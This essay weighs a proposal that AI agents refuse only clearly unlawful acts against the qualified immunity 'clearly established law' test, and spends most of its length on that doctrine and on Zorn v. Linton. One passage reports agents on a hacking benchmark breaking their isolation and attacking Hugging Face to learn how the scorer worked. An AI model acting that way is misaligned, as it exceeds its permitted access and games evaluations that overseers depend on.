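# The Clearly Established Law Test as a Model for AI Agents That Refuse Only Clear Violations of Law

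## The proposal that AI agents refuse only clearly unlawful acts

Under the clear-violation standard, an AI agent has a duty to refuse an act only if the act is clearly unlawful. Two doctrines in American law also depend on how clear the law is. Qualified immunity spares an official from paying damages unless the official violated "clearly established" law, meaning law so settled at the time that every reasonable official would have known the act was unlawful. Under the rule of lenity, courts read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if the statute is still ambiguous after interpretation. Both doctrines protect people, whereas the clear-violation standard uses their measure of clarity to decide when software has to refuse an order.

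An AI agent produces text and also acts through a computer, for example by browsing websites, writing and running programs, buying things and dealing with strangers online. In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though they think a statute would need a less demanding definition. People commit many crimes and torts (civil wrongs, such as fraud or negligence) using computers, and an agent with the same abilities can do the same harm.

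O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal to its principal (the person or organisation it works for) but obeys the law only when doing so benefits the principal. A henchman would still refuse to commit many crimes because of the consequences of getting caught. It has much less reason to refuse when its principal has little to fear from the courts, so they think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government.

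Earlier writers on the subject mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that read the law itself, in ordinary language, and work out what it requires, which current language models make plausible. Such agents would have to deal with every doubtful case in the law, most of which a short list of coded rules would have left out.

### Two open questions

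The article ends with a research agenda of ten questions, and two of them concern doubtful cases directly.

To judge whether an act is likely to break the law, an agent could predict how a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing than having the agent rely on its own reading of the legal materials, which they think raises two problems. The agent might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, which could threaten the stability of the legal order if agents did so readily. Or it might conclude that the law is indeterminate, meaning that the legal materials do not settle a single answer. The idea of predicting courts goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described a legal duty as nothing but a prediction of what courts will do. Whatever its merits as a theory of law, this approach ties the agent to a human authority that people already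 accept.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge gaps in court prediction. Many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, so there is no ruling to predict. An agent could also influence the outcome. If it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or persuade a president to grant a pardon, it might correctly predict that its principal would get away with the act, but that would not make the act lawful. They suggest restricting an agent's predictions in the way federal courts restrict their own when they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule on a point of state law. Nobody thinks a federal court may base such a prediction on the swing judge being easy to bribe.

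It also matters which court the agent looks to. If one trial judge's ruling could change what every law-following agent does, that judge would have a great deal of power, and an eccentric ruling would do more damage than it does now. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law for agents go first to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country.

The agenda's other question is how rigorously an agent should follow the law, and in particular when, if ever, it may do something that it predicts may be unlawful. The agenda's answer is "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. Nobody expects perfect compliance from people, partly because it is hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts, and some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues,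 2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, includes the same view. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automated monitoring could also lead to enforcement of rules that regulators rarely enforce and that legislators never meant anyone to apply so aggressively. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems around law, treats the required level of assurance as a design choice and lists probabilistic specifications as one option, but does not give a number.

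### Three zones

The clear-violation standard limits how rigorously an AI agent must follow the law by requiring it to refuse only clearly unlawful acts. Acts that are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful fall in an unclear zone, where the agent may proceed but does not have to. It can instead ask its principal, get a lawyer's opinion, or look for a safer way to reach the same goal.

A good deal of ordinary office work is neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder leaves the early work to a team of agents. One scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for product ideas, and a third writes growth forecasts for investors. The first may have breached the websites' terms of service, the second may have infringed someone's intellectual property, and the third may have committed fraudulent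 misrepresentation. Kolt says the answers depend on the facts and on some unresolved legal concepts. A forecast based on invented sales figures is clearly unlawful, and an honest one that states its assumptions is clearly lawful. But investors see many very rosy forecasts that rest on two or three generous assumptions, and those could be either.

### Two versions of the standard

"Clearly" can mean two different things here, and the choice changes what the agent does.

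In the court-prediction version, the agent estimates the probability *p* that a court would find the act unlawful, and refuses if *p* is above some high threshold, say 90 per cent. The obvious alternative is a threshold of 50 per cent, so that the agent refuses whenever the act is more likely than not to be unlawful. Suppose an agent gives each of a thousand acts a 60 per cent chance of being unlawful, and its estimates are right on average. With the 90 per cent threshold, it may do all of them, and about six hundred would be violations. If the threshold is 50 per cent, it refuses them all, including about four hundred that are lawful.

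A little arithmetic shows what a high threshold assumes. Let *H* be the harm from doing an act that turns out to be unlawful, and *R* the loss from refusing an act that turns out to be lawful. If the agent can only act or refuse, refusing is the better bet when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

If a needless refusal and a violation are equally bad, an agent should refuse when the probability that an act is unlawful exceeds 50 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent makes sense only if a needless refusal is nine times as bad as a violation. That might be about right for scraping a website. It is absurd for killing someone, because the violation is so much worse than a needless refusal that the threshold should be close to zero. A single high threshold for every kind of act therefore needs the further claim that the legality of the gravest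 acts is rarely uncertain.

In the settled-law version, the agent refuses when existing law forbids that kind of act, either in the plain words of a statute or in a holding, the part of a court's decision that binds later courts. This version is much closer to the clearly established test in qualified immunity, because the agent looks at what the law has already settled without making a forecast.

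The table compares the three rules on four acts. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Act | Refuse if more likely unlawful than not | Court prediction, 90 per cent threshold | Settled law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extorting money from a teenager (99 per cent) | Must refuse | Must refuse | Must refuse |
| Scraping a website, with courts divided (60 per cent) | Must refuse | May proceed | May proceed |
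| A new kind of act that no statute or case squarely covers, but that judges would plainly condemn (95 per cent) | Must refuse | Must refuse | May proceed |
| An act that a precedent forbids, where the highest court will probably overrule the precedent (20 per cent) | May proceed | May proceed | Must refuse |

The third row shows a real weakness of the settled-law version, since agents will presumably do things that nobody has done before. But that version better handles rules that never reach a court. A statute can plainly forbid an official from doing something even if no judge will ever hear the case, and an agent can learn this by reading the statute.

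### What the companies' own rules require

Some of the rules of conduct that AI companies publish for their models mention the law. Anthropic's original 2023 constitution for its model Claude, as quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, favours the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". Responses are therefore compared with each other, with no threshold for refusal. Kolt and colleagues note that the original constitution incorporated legal and quasi-legal texts, with principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but that the revised 2026 constitution does not incorporate such texts.

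OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, has a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws", under which the model should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. A note adds that legality is likely to be "more complex in many cases", for instance because the developer and user may be in different countries. The example beneath it is a simple case in which a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting and the model declines. A later version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, says that models "must not engage in illegal activity" and expressly covers illegal actions as well as illegal content.

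In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the hard rules that neither users nor developers can override. They bar behaviour that "could" help to cause a catastrophe or physical injury, "violate laws", or undermine the order of authority among instructions. If "could" governs the whole list, the rules forbid acts that might be illegal as well as those that clearly are, which is probably more than OpenAI meant. The company reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes such notices, so all of these wordings predate the current text. None of them specifies how sure a model must be that an act is illegal before it refuses.

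### The case for refusing only clear violations

The first half of the main argument for the standard is that the worst things an agent could do are usually clearly illegal, so a duty to refuse only clear violations would still stop them. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the dangers of lawless agents with two stories. In one, an agent working for criminals makes fake pornography of a sixteen-year-old and uses it to extort $90,000 in cryptocurrency from him. In the other, a president orders a team of military agents to assassinate an election opponent, and the agents hack the candidate's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. An agent would need no subtle legal judgment to refuse either job. Legislators seem to think similarly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI models, both refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft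 if a human committed it.

The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for some official acts, and lawyers disagree about whether that immunity would cover the order in the assassination story. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the killing would be murder either way. The act is clearly illegal even though it is unclear whether anyone can punish the president, and the clear-violation standard concerns only the act. An agent that instead predicted punishment would get this case wrong.

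The proposal is also meant to keep agents useful. An agent that refused every doubtful act would refuse much of what Kolt's startup founder wanted done. It could consult a human lawyer instead, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that doing so for every legal question would dramatically reduce its efficiency. They add that law-following AI would be much less attractive if it imposed a large and unavoidable burden. Companies would then have a reason to buy agents that would break the law for them.

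Most people would agree that an over-cautious agent is of little use, but some grave acts are not clearly illegal. These acts are most likely to occur in government, because courts never clarify many of the rules that bind the executive.

A recent incident does fit the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and many of them were unintentionally given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, although they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. One agent stayed out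 and called another agent's actions malicious, according to its paraphrased reasoning, which a reader quotes under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

People who broke into another company's systems to find out how their exam was marked would have a hard time arguing that the law was unclear. Both versions of the standard treat the attack as clearly unlawful, as does the more-likely-than-not rule. Choosing a different one would not have fixed the problem here, which was that the agents lacked a reliable disposition to refuse.

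In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how sure an agent should be and how strictly it should obey, but they do not offer the clearly established test as an answer. The clear-violation standard therefore combines a duty to refuse, taken from law-following AI, with a measure of clarity taken from qualified immunity and lenity. The combination is odd because *Law-Following AI* treats immunity doctrines as part of the problem. These doctrines often protect officials and the state from answering for lawless acts, which is one reason to want agents that refuse to commit such acts.

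## The clearly established law test in qualified immunity

### Suing an official for damages

In 1871 Congress passed a statute, now 42 U.S.C. § 1983, that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights. Congress wanted to give freed slaves in the South a way to enforce their new constitutional rights, which they could not count on those officials to respect. Under § 1983, "every person" who uses state authority to deprive someone of a federal right is "liable to the party injured". The Supreme Court allowed some similar suits against federal officials in 1971.

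The statute does not mention immunity, but *Is Qualified Immunity Unlawful?* (Baude, 2018) explains that this does not rule out immunity, because courts often read old defences into statutes that omit them. For example, someone accused of assault can plead self-defence even if the assault statute has no such exception.

The Supreme Court reasoned in this way in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967). In 1961, police in Mississippi arrested several people under a law against loitering when they would not leave a segregated bus terminal. Four years later, the Court seemed to hold the law unconstitutional in very similar circumstances. In *Pierson*, it decided that the officers could still escape liability if they had reasonably and in good faith believed the law to be valid. The Court borrowed this defence from the common law (law made by judges) on false arrest, under which an officer who had good grounds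 for an arrest is not liable just because the suspect turns out to be innocent.

Qualified immunity developed from this defence. Jeffries (2010), in *What's Wrong with Qualified Immunity?*, points out that it only blocks damages. A court can still order an official to stop, or exclude illegally obtained evidence from a criminal trial. Judges and legislators instead have absolute immunity for their official work, as do prosecutors for some of theirs. Local governments have no immunity, but people can sue them only for violations that result from an official policy or custom.

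### From good faith to an objective test

By the mid-1970s, an official needed both subjective and objective good faith to be immune from liability. According to the UNC School of Government (1983), subjective good faith meant that the official sincerely believed the conduct was lawful, and objective good faith meant that the official could not reasonably have known it was unlawful.

The subjective half was hard to settle without a trial, because plaintiffs could search an official's past for signs of malice and a judge could rarely rule out their finding some. The Supreme Court dropped that half in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982). A former federal employee had claimed that two of President Nixon's aides conspired to get him fired for testifying to Congress. Since *Harlow*, officials who exercise discretion are immune from damages unless they violate clearly established rights "of which a reasonable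 person would have known". The Court reasoned that nobody can expect officials to foresee how the law will develop, but that a competent official should know the law as it stands. Ravenell and Ross (2022), in *Qualified Immunity and Unqualified Assumptions*, note that courts seldom discuss an exception for officials who can prove that extraordinary circumstances kept them from knowing the law.

Immunity therefore depends on whether the law was clear, regardless of whether the official acted spitefully or sincerely. It is less obvious whether an official should be immune if they knew an act was unlawful but no court had clearly established that it was. *Harlow* seems to make that official immune. Yet in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) the Court described the defence as protecting "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law", which suggests that knowledge still matters.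 Preis (2025) observes that officers may not always admit to such knowledge.

In *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), an FBI agent had searched a family's home without a warrant, looking for a bank robbery suspect who was not there. The general right against unreasonable searches is as well established as any in American law, but the Court required a "more particularized" right, one clear enough at the time that "a reasonable official would understand that what he is doing violates that right". The Court did not require an earlier ruling that the very same act was unlawful, and judges have argued ever since about how close an earlier case has to be.

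### The test as a procedure

The official raises immunity as a defence, usually by asking the judge to end the case before trial. The court then considers whether the official violated a federal right (often called the constitutional question) and whether that right was clearly established when the official acted. The plaintiff gets damages only if both answers are yes.

In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), a police informant went into a man's house in Utah to buy drugs and signalled to officers outside, who came in without a warrant and arrested the seller. Several federal appeals courts had allowed such entries on a theory called "consent once removed", under which someone who lets in an undercover agent also consents to entry by the officers the agent calls. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Utah and neighbouring states, had never ruled on the theory. It held that the search was illegal,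 apparently because the undercover agent was a civilian, and denied the officers immunity. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that officers could reasonably rely on what other courts had approved, whether or not the search was legal.

Courts decide whether the law was clearly established by looking only at the law on the day of the act. In *Pearson*, the Tenth Circuit ruled that the search was illegal, but it did so years after the search, so the plaintiff could not use that ruling to show that the law had been clear at the time.

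It also matters which court made the law. Supreme Court decisions can clearly establish law, and lower courts usually accept published decisions of their own circuit too. But the Supreme Court has never held that a circuit's decisions are enough. As recently as March 2026, in a footnote in *Zorn v. Linton*, it chose to "assume without deciding" that they are. Since the Court hears only a few dozen cases a year, a ruling that they are not would leave very little clearly established law.

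Even on the usual assumption, the amount of clearly established law varies by region. In most circuits, only published opinions set binding precedent. *Unaccountable* (Tiezzi, McNamara and Pohl, 2024) found that the Seventh and Eighth Circuits published more than three-quarters of their qualified immunity opinions, while the Eleventh published fewer than a fifth. The study was produced for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents people suing officials and wants to abolish qualified immunity. Another of the institute's studies counted 216 statements of clearly established law in the Seventh Circuit and 236 in the Eighth, but only 101 in the Third, which is about the same size and publishes about a quarter of its opinions. Whether an act is clearly unlawful can therefore depend on whether the official works in Chicago (Seventh Circuit) or Philadelphia (Third Circuit).

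State law and internal rules do not count as clearly established law under this test. The Supreme Court held in *Davis v. Scherer* (1984) that officials do not lose their immunity merely by breaking a clear state regulation. Jeffries gives *Fields v. Prater* (2009) as an example. An interviewing board had ranked a Republican first among seven candidates to run a Virginia county's social services department. According to her complaint, the county's supervisors then dissolved the board and hired the candidate ranked last, the only active Democrat. The appeals court agreed that this would violate the First Amendment, but it granted immunity because no precedent dealt with that particular job. It did so even though state regulations expressly barred the supervisors from considering party affiliation, a rule printed prominently on the application form.

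The supervisors can hardly have been in doubt. Statutes already count under the settled-law version of the clear-violation standard, and this case suggests that regulations should too.

### "Every reasonable official"

In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), a man the government had detained as a witness sued former attorney general John Ashcroft. He claimed that officials were using witness warrants as a pretext for holding terrorism suspects they lacked the evidence to charge. The Supreme Court found no clearly established law against this. It wrote that a right is clearly established only if "every reasonable official" would have understood that the conduct violated it, and that existing precedent must have put the question "beyond debate".

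*Anderson* referred to "a reasonable official", which can mean a single imagined person of ordinary good sense, much like the "reasonable person" in negligence law. *al-Kidd*'s use of "every" could lead a court to look for one reasonable official who would have disagreed. If 95 out of 100 reasonable officials would have recognised an act as unlawful, the law is probably clear under *Anderson*'s wording, but it is not clear under *al-Kidd*'s.

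Judges do not survey officials, and the Court presented the new wording as if it were *Anderson*'s, but it has kept the stricter version. Perry (2025), in *Disqualifying the "Clearly Established" Test*, quotes *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018), in which the Court wrote that it is not enough for precedent to suggest a rule; every reasonable official must read the precedent as establishing the particular rule the plaintiff relies on. In *Zorn*, the majority wrote "every" and the three dissenting justices quoted *Anderson*'s "a".

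"Beyond debate" is also a very demanding standard if courts take it literally, since lawyers can debate almost any legal question. Disagreement among appeals courts is usually enough to make the law unclear. The Supreme Court has said it is unfair to make police pay damages for choosing the losing side of a question on which judges disagree.

### Skipping the constitutional question

From 2001 to 2009, under *Saucier v. Katz*, courts had to decide whether the official had violated a right before asking whether the right was clearly established. This order was meant to clarify the law for officials and later plaintiffs. *Pearson* made it optional, so a court can now dismiss a case because the law was unclear without clarifying it.

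*Rethinking the Order of Battle in Constitutional Torts* (Leong, 2010) lists the Supreme Court's reasons for letting courts grant immunity without deciding the constitutional question. Deciding a constitutional question that will not affect the outcome takes time, and early in a case the facts may be too uncertain to make good law. An official who loses on the constitutional question but wins on immunity may also be unable to appeal. Finally, courts traditionally avoid unnecessary constitutional rulings.

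The test's drawback is that it can leave the law unclear indefinitely. Suppose that police start using a new tracking device and someone sues. The court finds no precedent and dismisses the case without deciding whether the device is legal. Two years later, someone sues another department for using the same device. There is still no precedent, so that case fails too. Critics call this "constitutional stagnation". *Unclear and Unestablished* (Cohen, 2021) describes two cases in which the Supreme Court overturned Tenth Circuit decisions against police officers without deciding whether their use of force was constitutional.

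Nielson and Walker (2015), in *The New Qualified Immunity*, examined more than 800 published and unpublished appeals court decisions to measure how often courts skip the constitutional question. Courts skipped it in about one case in four, compared with less than 6 per cent under *Saucier*, according to Leong's review of the study on the legal scholarship site Jotwell.

Courts clarify the law most usefully when they find a violation but grant immunity, because later officials then have notice and the official who had none is not held liable. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that Nielson and Walker found only 43 such decisions among 844 opinions, or about 5 per cent. When the Ninth Circuit reached the constitutional question, it found a violation 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent for the Fifth Circuit.

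Judges' politics seem to influence these decisions somewhat. A follow-up study, which Nielson summarised in *Strategic Immunity* on the blog Notice & Comment, found that panels made up entirely of Republican appointees were more likely to reach the constitutional question and then find no violation. Panels made up entirely of Democratic appointees were the most likely to recognise a new right, and mixed panels showed no significant differences. One in five decisions recognising a new right went unpublished, so those decisions may not have clearly established the right.

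Leong doubts that requiring courts to decide the constitutional question would have helped plaintiffs. In earlier research she found that courts decided more constitutional questions under *Saucier*, but that the extra rulings favoured defendants. Judges may tend to find no violation because they are uncomfortable telling people that an official violated their rights but that they will get nothing for it. Jeffries replied that judges routinely decide related questions separately. Two other studies, which looked only at published opinions, got different results from Leong's, so the effect of *Saucier* on the content of the law remains uncertain.

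However, precedent develops more slowly when courts skip the question of whether conduct was unlawful, and the settled-law version of the clear-violation standard depends on precedent. If courts repeatedly decline to rule on a practice, its legality stays unclear no matter how many people it harms.

### The reasons for the protection

*The Intractability of Qualified Immunity* (Chen, 2018) identifies three problems with damages suits that the Supreme Court wanted to reduce. It is unfair to make officials pay for misjudging subtle points of constitutional law, especially as most are not lawyers. Officials who fear being sued may hesitate when they ought to act. And a lawsuit takes time and money even if the official wins. *A Qualified Defense of Qualified Immunity* (Nielson and Walker, 2018) presents the doctrine as an attempt to balance these concerns against the need to hold officials accountable.

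The fairness argument assumes that officials learn about court decisions. Ravenell and Ross surveyed twenty police departments and found that many officers never hear about recent rulings that bind them. An officer who has not heard of a precedent gets no warning from it, however similar its facts. But Ravenell and Ross think that *Harlow* also obliges officials to know the law, even if they usually do not.

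Officials also rarely pay damages themselves. Schwartz, in *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), cites her earlier finding that police officers' employers almost always pay for them. This greatly weakens the argument that immunity protects officials from financial ruin, but doesn't defeat it, because employers might be less willing to pay if immunity did not limit the number of awards.

The worry about hesitation is most convincing for police who must decide in seconds. Yet only 23 per cent of the appeals that Tiezzi and colleagues studied involved police accused of excessive force. In a random sample of 125 appeals about free speech and other First Amendment rights, 59 per cent involved claims of premeditated retaliation. Justice Clarence Thomas has asked why officials who have time to plan should get the same protection as an officer in a dangerous situation. Schwartz (2018) argues in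 *The Case Against Qualified Immunity* that even vigorous policing does not seem to need this protection.

### Does the doctrine have a legal basis?

Baude argues that the Supreme Court had no authority to create the modern defence, whatever its merits as policy. He examines and rejects three legal justifications that justices have offered for it.

The best-known justification for qualified immunity is the claim in *Pierson* that a good-faith defence already existed in 1871. Baude finds no such general defence. In 1804, for instance, the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a ship even though he had followed the president's instructions. Another justification is that immunity makes up for what some justices thought was an earlier mistake, when the Court read § 1983 to allow suits against officials who had broken state law as well as those who had followed it. Baude denies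 that this was a mistake. Even if it was, qualified immunity is an odd correction, because it also protects officials who followed state law.

The remaining justification is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to learn what is forbidden before they are punished or held liable for it. In *United States v. Lanier* (1997), the Court compared the clearly established test to the fair warning that criminal law requires. Baude objects that the rule of lenity belongs to criminal law, while § 1983 suits are civil. Ordinary civil defendants regularly pay damages for breaking rules whose application was uncertain until a court ruled.

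History offers some support for an immunity. Ravenell and Ross describe a common-law protection for officials who had to use their own judgment. An 1889 treatise justified it by arguing that a law requiring people to exercise judgment should forgive their honest mistakes. But officials lost the protection if they acted with malice or negligence, so it depended partly on their state of mind, which *Harlow* made irrelevant. Justice Antonin Scalia conceded in 1998 that the Court had not even claimed to follow the common law of 1871.

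The stronger reply relies on precedent. The Supreme Court is reluctant to overturn its own readings of statutes, because Congress can change a statute if it dislikes the result. According to a summary by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, Nielson and Walker later argued that critics should take their case to Congress and the state legislatures. Some states, including Colorado and New Mexico, now allow suits under state law in which officials cannot use the defence. Precedent is a good reason for the Court to leave the doctrine alone, but it does not show that the Court read § 1983 correctly.

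### How often the defence decides cases

Schwartz reviewed the dockets of 1,183 suits against state and local police in five federal trial districts over two years. Defendants could have raised qualified immunity in 979 of them, and courts dismissed 38 of those (3.9 per cent) on that ground. Seven of the dismissals came at the earliest stage, before the parties normally exchange evidence. The other 31 came at summary judgment, when a judge decides the case without a trial, often after the exchange of evidence that qualified immunity is supposed to prevent.

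The defence looks much more powerful in the appeals courts. Tiezzi and colleagues identified 5,526 appeals from 2010 to 2020 that raised it. Courts granted immunity in 54 per cent and denied it in 26 per cent, and the rest had mixed results or no ruling on immunity. The Fifth Circuit denied it in 16 per cent of appeals and the Fourth and Sixth in 41 per cent. The researchers coded 791 opinions by hand and used software trained on some of them to classify the rest. The software did well in tests on opinions it had not seen, so the institute's opposition to the defence gives little reason to distrust the totals.

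Both sets of figures can be right. Most suits settle or fail for other reasons, and many plaintiffs can plausibly describe a clear violation or point to a factual dispute that needs a trial. The immunity cases that reach an appeals court are mostly ones in which somebody thought the question worth contesting. Officials can also appeal a denial of immunity before the case ends, and such appeals made up about a third of the total. In one Nevada case, the official lost on immunity three times, and the family suing him waited from 2007 until 2019 for a final judgment.

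Counting dismissals also understates the defence's influence. Schwartz notes that the threat of the defence may lead people to settle for less, drop their claims or never sue, and a study of dockets cannot count suits that were never filed.

None of these figures measures how often the law is unclear. A court may grant immunity because the official did nothing unlawful or because the law was unsettled, and the 54 per cent includes both. Tiezzi and colleagues considered separating the two, but in about a quarter of the opinions granting immunity, the experienced lawyers who read them could not tell which reason the court had relied on.

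## How similar an earlier case must be

Courts usually decide whether the law was clear by looking for an earlier case like the one before them. But any two events differ in some respect, so whether the earlier case covers the new one depends on which facts the court includes when it describes the earlier case. Lawyers use the term "level of generality" for how broadly or narrowly a court describes a right or an earlier case.

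In *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018), for example, police in Nashville released a dog on Baxter, a burglary suspect who was sitting on the ground with his hands up. The Sixth Circuit had already ruled against an officer whose dog attacked suspects who were lying down. That ruling would have covered Baxter too if it applied to any suspect who has surrendered, but the court in effect limited it to suspects who lie down and granted the police immunity.

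### The wristlock in *Zorn v. Linton*

The Supreme Court divided over a similar problem in *Zorn v. Linton* in March 2026. On 8 January 2015, protesters demanding universal healthcare held a sit-in at the Vermont state capitol during the governor's inauguration. When the building closed for the night, 29 of them stayed on the floor of the legislative chamber with arms linked. Police said they would arrest anyone who did not leave, then removed the protesters one at a time. Some stood up and walked out, and officers lifted or dragged the others.

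After more than a dozen arrests, Sergeant Jacob Zorn came to Shela Linton. He unlinked her arm from her neighbour's, put it behind her back and twisted it into a rear wristlock. She cried out, and he asked her several times to stand up. When she refused, he said he would ask once more and then use "more pain compliance". She refused again, so he put pressure on her wrist and lifted her to her feet. She fell back to the floor, and three officers carried her out by her arms and legs. Linton sued Zorn for excessive force, alleging permanent damage to her wrist and shoulder as well as post-traumatic stress disorder.

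Her main precedent was *Amnesty America v. West Hartford*, a 2004 decision by the Second Circuit, the appeals court for Vermont, Connecticut and New York. Anti-abortion protesters had chained themselves together outside a women's health centre. They claimed that police rammed one protester's head into a wall, dragged another across the ground, and lifted two more with rear wristlocks, throwing one of them down. The trial judge ruled for the police without a trial. The Second Circuit reversed and sent the case to a jury because it thought jurors could reasonably find that the officers had inflicted pain gratuitously.

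In Linton's case, the Second Circuit held that *Amnesty America* had clearly established a rule against the gratuitous use of painful holds, such as a rear wristlock, on a protester who only passively resists arrest. The court denied Zorn immunity and ordered a trial.

### Four descriptions of one arrest

The table describes what Zorn allegedly did wrong at four levels of generality.

| What the law would have to forbid | Was it clearly established in January 2015? |
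|---|---|
| Using excessive force | Everyone accepts this rule, but the Supreme Court considers it too general to count |
| Gratuitously using painful holds on a protester who resists only passively | Yes, according to the Second Circuit; the Supreme Court majority found this too general as well |
| Using a rear wristlock to move a passively resisting protester after warning her | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
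| Using a rear wristlock on a protester sitting with linked arms in a closed state capitol, after more than a dozen other arrests, several requests to stand and a final warning | No, because no earlier case has all of these facts |

If courts used only the first description, the law would be clearly established in every excessive force case, so immunity would never protect an officer who had used too much force. If they used only the last, immunity would protect almost every officer. Judges therefore argue about the two in the middle. The settled-law version of the clear-violation standard raises the same problem, because an agent refuses if existing law forbids "that kind of act", and someone has to decide how broadly to define the kind.

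### Why the justices disagreed

The Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit in an unsigned opinion, without full briefing or oral argument. Howe reports in *Court reverses ruling on qualified immunity, denies review of death-row case* that the justices had considered the case at nine private conferences.

The majority relied on two differences between the cases. First, Zorn had repeatedly warned Linton that he would use more force, but nothing indicated that the officers in *Amnesty America* had given such warnings. Second, the court in *Amnesty America* never held that the force was unlawful. It left that question to a jury and said it was "entirely possible" that a jury would find the force reasonable. It also cited with approval a California case in which police warned protesters and then used wristlocks to move them.

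The majority also rejected the Second Circuit's statement of the rule. Even if *Amnesty America* had established it, the rule did not specify which circumstances make force "gratuitous", so an officer could not have learned from it whether a wristlock after repeated warnings was illegal.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She had written *Amnesty America* as a judge on the Second Circuit, according to *Orders from Monday* (2026), a post on a civil rights law blog. She pointed out that the police in that case had reportedly used painful holds only after failing to talk the protesters into moving. On Linton's account, which the Court had to accept before a trial, Zorn gave no warning before the first wristlock. About five seconds after approaching her, and after an officer had said only "ma'am?", he and another officer unlinked her arms. The only remaining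 difference was that Zorn had warned Linton again once he was already holding her wrist. If that was enough to distinguish the cases, Sotomayor wrote, the majority was essentially requiring an identical case, which the Court has repeatedly said a plaintiff does not need.

She thought the majority had also misunderstood why the Second Circuit sent *Amnesty America* to a jury. The court did so because the two sides disagreed about what had happened, but it still held that the force could be excessive if the protesters' account was true.

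The majority has the better argument about the word "gratuitous". Force is gratuitous when there is no good reason for it, and the dispute was about whether Zorn had a good reason. Sotomayor's statement that a rear wristlock on a passive protester "could constitute excessive force" does not quite solve the problem, because an officer who knows that a hold could be illegal still does not know when it is.

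But the majority's argument about holdings could affect many other cases. Judges often rule on immunity before a trial, when they have to assume that the plaintiff's account is true. They can then hold only that the force would be unlawful if that account is true. If such rulings do not count as finding a violation, plaintiffs will lose many of the precedents they now rely on, a consequence the majority did not discuss.

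### How courts have used *Zorn*

Four weeks later the Court applied *Zorn* to a death in Las Vegas. In March 2019 Roy Scott, who had paranoid schizophrenia, called the police because he believed people with a saw were outside his apartment. He came out holding a metal pipe, dropped it when two officers told him to, and handed over a knife, handle first. They did not suspect him of a crime. When he said he was too paranoid to face the wall, they pulled him to the ground and rolled him onto his stomach. One officer put his weight on Scott's back and neck for one or two minutes. Scott stopped responding and died.

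In *Scott v. Smith*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and California, denied the officers immunity. It relied on *Drummond v. City of Anaheim* (2003), in which officers had knelt on the back and neck of another unarmed, mentally ill man whom they were detaining for his own safety. The officers in Scott's case argued that Drummond was already in handcuffs, whereas Scott was not. Writing for a unanimous panel, Desai (2024) answered that Scott was similarly restrained because officers were holding his hands behind his back. She added that if courts define a right in too much detail, officials can "define away all potential claims".

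Desai accepted that some differences matter. A few months earlier, in *Perez v. City of Fresno*, the Ninth Circuit had granted immunity to officers who pressed down on a man at a paramedic's direction. She distinguished that case because nobody with medical training had told the officers in Las Vegas what to do.

On 20 April, in a short order in *Smith v. Scott* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's decision and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Zorn*. The order did not grant the officers immunity. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson would have left the decision alone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *An Unusual GVR With Three Dissenting Votes* (2026) called their dissents very unusual, because justices rarely object to giving a lower court a chance to apply a new precedent. (GVR is short for "grant, vacate and remand".) Balls & Strikes, a site critical of the Court's conservative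 majority, expects that Scott's daughter will probably never hold the officers liable.

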